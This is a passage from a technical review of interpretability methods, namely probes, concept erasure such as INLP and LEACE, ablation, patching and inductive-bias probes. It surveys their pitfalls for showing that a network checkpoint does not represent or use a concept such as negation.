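*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that store several values along the same directions, at different magnitudes, so different labels would not have helped with them.

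Suppose a network has to remember whether each of three sentences is affirmative (+1) or negated (−1), and has only one number to do it with. It can store

*h* = *s*₁ + 0.4*s*₂ + 0.16*s*₃

If *h* is 0.76, it is positive, so the first sentence is affirmative. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is negated. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is affirmative. This works whenever the scaling factor γ is below one half, because the later terms add up to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the term being read, and that ratio is then below 1.

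A linear probe can only compare *h* with a threshold. When all eight combinations are equally common, it does this well:

| Sentence | Scale | Best accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 100% |
| Second | 0.4 | 75% |
| Third | 0.16 | 62.5% |

Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onion representations" because a reader has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single list of activations, to memorise up to nine random symbols and repeat them. With 64 activations, the network repeated 97 per cent of sequences perfectly. From the same activations, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of the sequences and a nonlinear probe 4 per cent. The team first looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and found neither.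 They worked out the code only after noticing that the network's gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters, closed gradually over the sequence. A probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time then recovered 97 per cent of the sequences.

An ordinary positive control would not have prevented the mistake. The team also trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. The linear probe recovered 89 per cent of sequences from these networks, and the nonlinear probe recovered 95 per cent. Both probes therefore work on networks of this size and task if the symbols are stored in a more accessible form. A positive control shows only that a test can detect the concept in the form the control network uses. This matters for claims about checkpoints, because a network may store a concept differently early in training than it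 does when finished.

It is unclear how common onion codes are. They suit sequences that the network will read back in order. Csordás and colleagues found that networks with 512 or more activations used separate directions for each position instead. They suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, but did not test this.

### Concepts arranged in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day α lies near the point

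(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Neither coordinate identifies the day by itself. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same cosine.

How well a linear probe does on a perfect circle depends on the question:

- It can pick out Wednesday, because a straight line can cut off one corner of a heptagon.
- It cannot pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because no line separates them from the days in between. It gets at most five of the seven days right.
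- If it has to predict the day's number, its R² cannot exceed 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the numbers 6 and 0.

Real activations have other dimensions that may help the probe, but a researcher who probed only for the day's number could seriously underestimate what the network represents.

Engels and colleagues avoided this by training a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine together. They tested models on 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. They then moved the activations for the day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else at that token with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing all the activations at that token with those for the other day. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but solved only 8 of the 49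 problems, about what guessing would give, so its answers alone would have suggested that it had no such representation.

A circle can also mislead people about where to look for related concepts. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle also represents time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times on each day. Changing the time moved the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved them about as far as changing the time did. Moving the activations halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure.

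The model represents the time of day, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activations the same distance in a direction outside that plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Someone who looked for the time only between the days on the circle could have wrongly reported that the model does not represent it.

### More concepts than dimensions

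Many researchers think that language models represent more concepts than they have activations, an arrangement known as superposition. Each concept has its own direction, and the activations are the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present:

*y* = W*z*

Here *z* lists how strongly each concept is present, and the columns of W are the directions. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. This interference is tolerable if only a few concepts are present at a time.

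Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear probe may fail to read a concept even when the network stores it linearly, as a direction. For example, five concepts, A to E, could have directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, with at most two concepts present at once. The 16 possible combinations all produce different activations, so the activations always determine which concepts are present. But B and E, the neighbours of A, add up to a point 0.62 of the way along A's direction, while A and C add up to a point only 0.19 of the way along it. No linear probe for A can classify more than 14 of the 16 combinations correctly.

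For larger numbers, Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite results on how many dimensions the activations need if *k* of *N* concepts are present at a time:

nonlinear recovery: about *k* log(*N*/*k*)

linear recovery, with a small error allowed: at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*N*/*k*)

For a million concepts with 100 present at once, the formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors, but a typical layer with 4,096 activations lies between them.

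Superposition is a better explanation for a disappointing probe score than for a score at chance. In the example with five concepts, the linear probe gets 14 of the 16 combinations right, while always answering that A is absent gets 11, so the probe's score would still be clear evidence that the network represents A. A bigger problem arises when the concepts that occur together in the test data differ from those in the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe can be perfect on the combinations in its training data and fail on new ones. If a researcher trains a probe for negation on statements and tests it on questions, a poor score may reflect interference from the network's representation of questions.

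### Other tokens and layers

A concept may also be stored in a familiar form but at a different token or layer than expected. In the weekday problems, Mistral 7B copies the day to the last token of the prompt only at layers 15 to 17. A probe on the last token at layer 10 would miss the day because it hasn't been copied there yet. Changing the activations at the day's own token in layer 20 would be too late to affect the answer, because the model has already copied the day. Either result could look like evidence that the model does not represent the day.

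Moving a probe by as little as half a layer can change its result. In the Othello network, a linear probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first attention module and 98.9 per cent immediately after it. Before that module, the activations at each token held only that token's own move.

A transformer need not gather a concept into one token, because later layers can read from any earlier token. The network may also store items jointly. In the recurrent networks with 256 activations, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace about half of the remembered symbols, chosen at random, by altering a separate set of directions for each position. This produced the intended sequence 18 per cent of the time. Using directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols, they succeeded 97 per cent of the time, but they changed only one symbol at a time in that test,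 so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Showing that a concept is absent therefore also requires probes that read several tokens together.

### Gaps in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, which may reduce this guesswork, but its dictionary leaves a lot out. If none of its tens of thousands of features responds to negation, that is only weak evidence that the network has no concept of negation.

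Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error of sparse autoencoders, which is the activations minus the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. A linear function of the activations predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variation, depending on the autoencoder and the layer, which should not happen if the autoencoders missed only random noise. They take this to mean that the autoencoders mostly miss large sets of directions. Larger autoencoders had large errors on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones, so a bigger autoencoder may not capture what is missing. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions made the model's predictions worse, and both the predictable and the unpredictable parts of the error contributed to this.

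They also cite earlier work showing that whether an autoencoder learns a feature for a concept depends on how often the concept occurs in the text, so rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Situational awareness could be one of them. If Wheaton is right that internet text contains little that would develop it, an autoencoder trained on such text would probably lack a feature for it even if the network had the concept.

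A concept can also be in the dictionary without having a feature of its own. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. A probe using all of an autoencoder's features recovered these concepts almost perfectly, but it usually needed about ten features per concept to perform at its best. For example, a dictionary might split negation into features for "did not", "never" and "cannot". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that such splitting is unavoidable when concepts form a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a similar problem with curved arrangements such as circles, where each feature may cover only a small patch and make no sense by itself.

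The directions in a dictionary can also be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the true directions, and found that the autoencoders had learned substantially different ones. A method that searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions, but not as well when given the autoencoders' directions.

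In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with five ordinary methods that read the raw activations. They ran text from 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, through Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained the feature-based probes on up to 128 features that differed most between the two classes. A feature-based probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. When they used validation scores to choose a method for each task, including feature-based probes among the options slightly lowered the average score on the test data. They also expected features to help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no overall improvement in those conditions.

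Mueller and colleagues likewise found that supervised probes clearly beat single autoencoder features, and they recommend supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. It always is when a researcher wants to establish that a particular concept is absent. A dictionary can still reveal forms that nobody had thought of. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circle of days this way, by grouping similar features. But if a probe has already failed to find a concept, the lack of a matching feature adds little evidence that the concept is absent.

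### An order for the search

It makes sense to begin with methods that can compute little themselves, because their successes are the easiest to interpret:

1. Fit linear probes at every layer and token, before and after each attention module, and to averages over tokens.
2. Repeat this with other descriptions of the concept, especially relative ones such as "mine" and "yours" or agreement with the previous speaker.
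3. Fit linear probes with several outputs, such as a cosine and a sine, for concepts that have an order or a cycle.
4. Test the probes on new combinations of concepts, in case interference hides the one of interest.
5. Look through sparse autoencoder features, singly and in groups, for forms worth testing with labelled data.
6. Fit small nonlinear probes, and look for better labels if they beat the linear ones.
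7. Build probes around what the network seems to do, such as peeling off one value at a time, or train a copy of its remaining layers to output the concept.

Widening the search multiplies the number of tests. A 32-layer network reading ten tokens has 320 places to test, and trying five descriptions of the concept with three kinds of probe at each place makes 4,800 tests. At the 5 per cent level, about 240 of them would look significant by chance even if the activations held no trace of the concept. Running the whole search on untrained networks as well, and comparing only the best scores, corrects for this. Showing absence across the wider search does not take much more data. If there is no real gain in any test, about 3,100 independent test cases give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 5-point gain in all 4,800 tests, compared with 2,400 cases for the original 320.

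A more serious problem is that a stronger probe may compute the concept itself. A short program can work out an Othello board from the list of moves, and the moves can be recovered from almost any layer's activations. A powerful enough probe with enough training would therefore find the board in an untrained network too. The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used had only two layers, and its 25 per cent error on the untrained network shows that it could not do this. Each stronger probe also needs to be tested on an untrained network.

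One reasonable limit on a probe's complexity is that of the layers that remain in the network. Csordás and colleagues trained a new copy of their network's decoding stage as a probe, and it recovered 98 per cent of the sequences. If such a copy fails despite thorough training, the network's later layers probably don't extract the concept either. Success is harder to interpret, because the copy may have learned a computation that the original layers never perform.

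## Testing whether the network uses the concept

Even if a thorough search finds a probe that can read negation from a checkpoint's activations, the checkpoint might not use that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that this happens by training networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless.

Researchers trained several older kinds of sentence encoder to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. One group of networks trained on about 70,000 pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Another group trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences in the past and the present. For one design, the probes were right 82.8 per cent of the time on the network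 trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent on the other. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. When these were replaced with random vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and about equal. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet probes could identify which strings contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

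### Erasing a concept and measuring the damage

If a network relies on a concept, removing the concept from its activations should change its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on the activations at some layer.
2. Remove the part of the activations that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove what it reads, until no probe beats the commonest label by more than a point.
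4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how its outputs change.

For a probe with weights *w*, the removal step is

*h*(new) = *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*

After it, the probe gives every input the same score. Researchers call the repeated version iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

Elazar and colleagues applied this test to BERT's ability to predict words in a sentence. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

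| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Words right before | After erasing it | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in layers before the one tested, so the result does not show that BERT never uses them.

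### Erasing by equalising averages

INLP can remove far more than the concept. Suppose one activation holds a sentence's length, plus 1 if the sentence is negated, and another holds the length alone. The best linear probe for negation subtracts the second from the first. Removing that direction replaces both activations with their average, which is the length, plus ½ if the sentence is negated. A second probe can still use this number to predict negation slightly better than chance. Removing the second probe's direction sets both activations to zero, which erases the length as well as the negation.

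LEACE, the method introduced in the paper of that name, avoids this by giving every label the same average activations, which is enough to stop any linear probe from beating a constant guess on log loss. For a yes-or-no concept, let δ be the average activations of negated sentences minus those of the others, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The formula in *LEACE* then reduces to

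*h*(new) = *h* − *s*(*h*) δ, where *s*(*h*) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The score *s* is on average exactly 1 higher for negated sentences than for the others, so subtracting *s* times δ moves both averages to μ. Many scores would do this, and the factor Σ⁻¹ selects the one that changes the activations least. In the sentence-length example, *s* is the first activation minus the second, up to a constant, so LEACE removes negation from the first activation and leaves length in both.

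The difference is large in real networks. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which had only mild effects before layer 8.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method that removes the directions between class averages. BERT named 94.1 per cent of words correctly before erasure. Each cell gives its accuracy afterwards, with the result of removing as many random directions in brackets:

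| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses them. The other two methods removed between 12 and 45 directions, while INLP removed hundreds, and erasure always did more damage than the random control. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Erasing coarse parts of speech reduced performance by 32 points in the original study, 21 in the repetition with INLP, and 4 with LEACE.

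Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the network and fine-tuned it to use them. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 per cent after INLP. INLP had evidently removed other information that the labels could not replace.

When a researcher wants to show that a network does not use a concept, erasing too much is safer than erasing too little. If removing the concept along with much else leaves behaviour unchanged, as it did for phrase boundaries, the network probably did not need the concept at that point. If a more precise method has no effect, the researcher also has to show that it removed all the information about the concept that the network could have used.

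### Correlated features

Erasure can also remove features other than the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe may rely on a correlated feature even when the concept alone would give it perfect accuracy. Suppose one activation is +1 for negated sentences and −1 for others. A second activation indicates whether two sentences contradict each other, and in the cases closest to the boundary it is +½ for negated sentences and −½ for others. A probe that uses only the first activation separates the two groups with a margin of 1. If it also gives the second activation half as much weight, the margin grows to √1.25, or about 1.12. Ordinary training on separable data tends towards the widest margin, so the probe uses both activations. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the network's signal for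 contradiction.

They tested this on the same kind of task as Ravichander and colleagues. In the standard collection of sentence pairs, words like "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictory pairs. They trained classifiers to detect contradiction on data where negation took only one value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and INLP should not have affected their performance. But INLP reduced the classifiers to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, though not when they were uncorrelated. In the correlated case, someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifiers relied on negation.

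LEACE can have the same problem, because it equalises the averages of every activation, including any that carry the contradiction signal. The remedy for either method is to fit the erasure on data where the concept is independent of whatever else matters for the task. Kumar and colleagues also propose running the erasure test on a classifier known not to use the concept, to check that it finds no use there.

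### Ablation and patching

Researchers can intervene on a part of the network, such as an attention head (one of the units that move information between tokens), instead of on a concept. To ablate a head, they replace its output with zero, its average output, or its output on a randomly chosen input. To patch a head, they replace its output with its output on a specific other input. To test for negation, for example, they could run the network on "She did not leave", store the head's output, and insert it while the network processes "She did leave".

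Patching works in two directions, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows to be different measurements. Let *Y* be some measure of the output, such as how strongly the network prefers the right answer:

noising effect = *Y*(original input) − *Y*(original input, with the head's output from the other input)

denoising effect = *Y*(other input, with the head's output from the original input) − *Y*(other input)

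Noising tests whether the network needs the head's information to produce the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that information is enough to restore the behaviour when everything else comes from the other input.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures every intervention by how far it moves a component from its value on one input towards its value on a matched input of the opposite class. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.2 on negated sentences and −1.8 on others. Setting it to zero on a negated sentence moves it only a tenth of the way to −1.8, so the lack of an effect would mean little. If the neuron instead output 3 on negated sentences and 2 on others, setting it to zero would move it three times the full distance and might cause damage unrelated to negation.

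An intervention can also act on the wrong part of the network. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The program set a slice of the attention module's output to zero after the module had already mixed the heads together. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

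### Backup components

Correct ablation of a component that the network uses may still have no effect, because another component compensates. Suppose the network's answer depends on a signal *s*. One head writes *s* to the output, and a later head writes *s* minus whatever the first has written:

| Removed | First head writes | Second head writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *s* | 0 | *s* |
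| First head | 0 | *s* | *s* |
| Second head | *s* | 0 | *s* |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, although the network depends entirely on the signal they carry.

GPT-2 small does something similar when it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help it to answer "Mary". It prefers the right name by an average margin of 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers that margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads lowers the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

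Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that measurements of single components in the intact network can be identical for a dormant backup and a component that does nothing. Their method therefore measures each candidate twice:

score = effect of removing it after the main components are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

A backup component becomes more important once the main components are removed, while an irrelevant one stays irrelevant. On GPT-2, a score based on this change ranked the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best standard method that used only the intact network scored 0.665, and measuring importance only after the removal gave at most 0.767. Removing other sets of three heads that hurt the network about as much lowered the AUROC to 0.40, which suggests that damage alone does not expose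 the backups.

The method requires knowing the main components in advance. Someone trying to show that a network never uses negation has no list of such components, since any component on it would refute the claim. They can remove components in groups instead. Kousar and Zia (2026) found in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* that removing every block of one type from MambaVision, a family of image classifiers, did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

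Removing a group of components can also mislead, because some components work against the behaviour. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that in GPT-2, patching all 144 heads with their outputs on a prompt with other names lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads known to produce the behaviour lowered it by 4.75. With those 26 patched, the other heads pushed towards the wrong name, so patching them too made the drop smaller.

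Denoising detects some components that noising misses. One of GPT-2's three main heads had a noising effect of only 0.29 but a denoising effect of 2.58. The head isn't redundant during denoising, because the rest of the network has the wrong information. But denoising showed only small effects for the heads that detect repeated names. These heads come early in a chain of components, and restoring one component does little unless the others are restored too. A claim that the network does not use a concept should therefore be based on both tests.

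Researchers disagree about whether backups lie dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components already oppose the main ones in the intact network, and that ablation merely removes this opposition. They gradually changed the neurons that carry the verdict when four language models judge statements true or false, and the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion, with no sign of a switch. The second head in the table fits both descriptions, because it writes nothing in the intact network but does so by always subtracting the first head's output. On either account, removing one component understates what the network relies on.

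### Copies of the concept elsewhere

Erasing a concept from the activations at one token and layer doesn't erase it from the others. If a researcher removes all information about "not" from the activations at "leave", the next attention module can copy it back from the activations at "not". *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept at every token and layer. The researcher has to fit the erasures in order, starting from the first layer, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive.

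In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method raised it to 3.24. *LEACE* attributes the extra loss to damage to other information, so the older method would have exaggerated how much the model uses parts of speech.

These erasures are still linear, so LEACE could leave intact a nonlinear encoding that a later layer might use, such as the onion codes that Csordás and colleagues found. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes equal averages over all inputs from equal averages within each class of a task, and a concept can remain detectable when only the overall averages are equal. Suppose negation raises an activation by 1 in statements and lowers it by 1 in questions. With equal numbers of statements and questions, the average activation is the same with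 and without negation, so LEACE changes nothing. But a layer that can tell questions from statements can still use the activation to detect negation.

*LEACE* conjectures that researchers generally cannot erase every nonlinear trace of a concept without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted. After an erasure, a researcher should at least train new nonlinear probes at the same layer and at later ones, and report what the probes can still detect.

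### Measures and inputs that cannot show an effect

An intervention can change a network without changing the score that a researcher uses. GPT-2 small got 0 per cent of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5 per cent right when continuing a repeated list of words. On that task, removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for a randomly chosen head. A drop of 0.41 takes a typical probability from about 0.44 to 0.29, which can leave the right word ranked first and accuracy unchanged.

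Averaging can hide an effect even when it is measured with log-probability. If erasing negation makes the right answer more likely in half the sentences and less likely in the other half, the mean change may be zero. Elazar and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much the whole distribution of predicted words changes. It is never negative, so opposite changes can't cancel out in the average.

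The test inputs can also hide an effect. In the experiments on phrase boundaries, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT hardly needed the rest of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiments with that word hidden. Erasing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2, compared with 57.5 and 57.3 after the corresponding random removals. These differences are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to predict a word from its context.

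The choice of the second input determines what patching can reveal. Swapping the two names in the sentence about Mary and John leaves a repeated name in both versions, so GPT-2's heads for detecting repetition behave similarly in each. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, all four heads of one such type ranked outside the top 26 of 144 with these pairs, but one of them ranked second when the second input contained no repeated name. To test for negation, the two inputs have to differ in whether the event happened, and the network has to be asked a question whose answer depends on that difference.

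### Damage that has nothing to do with the concept

An effect can also mislead, because almost any change to a network's activations does some harm to its performance. Someone defending Wheaton's argument could mistake general damage from an erasure for evidence that the network relies on a concept of the base goal.

Removing the same number of random directions is a common control, but it doesn't match the size of the change. If the activations vary widely along the concept's direction and hardly at all along the random ones, erasing the concept changes the activations much more. Kousar and Zia match the size exactly by taking the change that an ablation makes at each position, shuffling it among the activations there, and applying the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and is applied at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

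In a test on 50,000 images, replacing a block's output with its average lowered the smallest MambaVision model's accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The control, which used shuffled changes, lowered it by almost exactly as much; the 90 per cent interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two other image classifiers, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points and 1.0 point more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect a difference. A researcher who saw only the MambaVision ablations might have credited each block with a specific role, even though most of the lost accuracy came from disturbing the network at that point.

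A successful patch can also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use for the concept. Kousar and Zia cite earlier work on such dormant pathways in language models. Suppose activation A is 1 for negated sentences and 0 for others, but later layers do not use it. Activation B affects the answer but never varies with negation. A researcher patches only the direction that weights A and B equally, replacing its value for an affirmative sentence with its value for a negated one. This raises both activations by ½, and the change in B changes the answer. Patching all the activations at that layer would change only A, so the answer would stay the same. If patching one direction changes the answer more than patching the whole layer, there is therefore reason to suspect a dormant pathway.

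### If the map can be anything

Patching along a direction assumes that the network stores the concept linearly. To allow for other encodings, a researcher can first transform the activations with a more complicated map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if there is no limit on the map's complexity, some map will align any network with any algorithm. Successful patching through an unrestricted map is therefore not evidence that the network uses the concept.

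A researcher can test whether a network implements a particular algorithm by intervening on its activations. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm first records which of the two people acts in the second part, then outputs the other name. The researcher trains an invertible map φ that turns the activations into new variables, and assigns some of these to the algorithm's intermediate step. The researcher then replaces the values of the assigned variables with their values from a second prompt, converts all the variables back into activations with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap.

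Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the task it solves, under five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
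- The network solves the task.

The result holds because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's step itself, and output activations that make the network produce the required answer.

The proof does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data. But in the paper's experiments with Pythia language models, nonlinear maps matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of test cases even when the models had random weights. They also matched it to small, fully trained models that cannot do the task. For small random networks on a task about comparing numbers, the best score was above 80 per cent.

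Anyone claiming that a network does not use a concept has to specify which maps between the network and an algorithm the claim covers. If a suitable algorithm with an intermediate step for negation exists, an unrestricted map can match it to almost any network, including one that has learned nothing. "The checkpoint does not use negation" would then be false of nearly every checkpoint.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and there are good reasons for this limit. Each module of a transformer begins by multiplying its input by weights, so it can easily pick up a concept stored along a direction. Linear maps also can't compute much of the algorithm themselves. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly only after the model was fully trained, and their scores rose along with the model's own performance. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched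 the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything.

However, linear maps miss concepts that the network stores in another form. In the number-comparison task, the linear match dropped sharply at the third layer of a trained network, while nonlinear maps still matched almost perfectly. The network may have stored the intermediate results nonlinearly at that layer, or the nonlinear maps may have computed the results themselves. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

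To support a claim that a network does not use a concept, researchers can use untrained copies of the network to limit how complex their maps should be. They run maps of increasing complexity on both the checkpoint and the untrained copies. Once the maps succeed on the copies, their success on the checkpoint is uninformative. If the checkpoint does no better than the copies at any level of complexity where the copies still fail, the test gives no sign that the checkpoint has learned to use the concept in a form those maps can detect.

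### What to report

As with probes, a small effect is evidence of disuse only if the researcher says how small it had to be. Kousar and Zia set their limit at 0.10 percentage points before the main runs. They justified it partly by the variation between different shuffles of the same change, typically 0.05 points for a single block. They also warn that a fixed limit is easy to meet when changing the blocks does little total damage. An effect of 0.1 points is small if the whole behaviour accounts for 40 points, but large if it accounts for only 0.3. Relative to the total damage, the part specific to each block's content was about as large in MambaVision as in one of the other two classifiers.

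A report that a checkpoint does not use negation should therefore include:

- the tasks and inputs, with evidence that the right answers depend on negation
- a graded measure of behaviour, and the smallest change in it that would matter, chosen in advance and compared with the size of the whole behaviour
- the layers and tokens where the researcher intervened, and what new probes could still read afterwards
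- the class of maps or erasures that the claim covers, with results for untrained networks
- the effects of removing groups of components as well as single ones, and of patching in both directions
- the same procedure applied to a later checkpoint that does use negation, where it should find an effect at least as large as the chosen limit

If the later checkpoint uses negation through a single head and the early one spreads it over several redundant heads, the procedure could detect negation in the later checkpoint, which serves as the control, and still miss it in the early one. Researchers could test for this by building a known dependence on negation into the early checkpoint, with a backup that takes over when the main part fails.

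## Testing how readily the network learns the concept

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a checkpoint on two labelled sentences, "He left" (0) and "He did not leave" (1), and then has it label "She failed to leave". One rule that fits both examples assigns 1 to sentences denying that someone left, so it labels the new sentence 1. Another assigns 1 to sentences containing "not", so it labels the new sentence 0. Since both rules fit the examples, which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning what it already tends to learn. A network that has the concept of denial should tend to generalise by meaning after only a few examples.

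A test built on this idea doesn't require anyone to know where or in what form the network stores the concept.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned the idea into a procedure. The researcher first assigns every input to a state, such as "she left" or "she stayed", and then proceeds as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
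2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few inputs labelled this way.
3. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a new copy, and compare the answers.

Two scores summarise the answers. Write *f*(*x*) for a copy's answer to input *x*:

agreement (R-IB) = the probability that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ share a state

separation (D-IB) = 1 − the probability that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) when they are in different states

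For example, the four test sentences could be "She left", "She did not stay", "She stayed" and "She did not leave". The first two mean that she left, and the last two mean that she stayed. Each copy of the network is trained only on "He left" and "He did not leave", with whatever labels have been assigned to leaving and staying. The table shows three imaginary networks' answers to the test sentences, in the order above.

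| Labels for leaving, staying | Follows the meaning | Follows the word "not" | Always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
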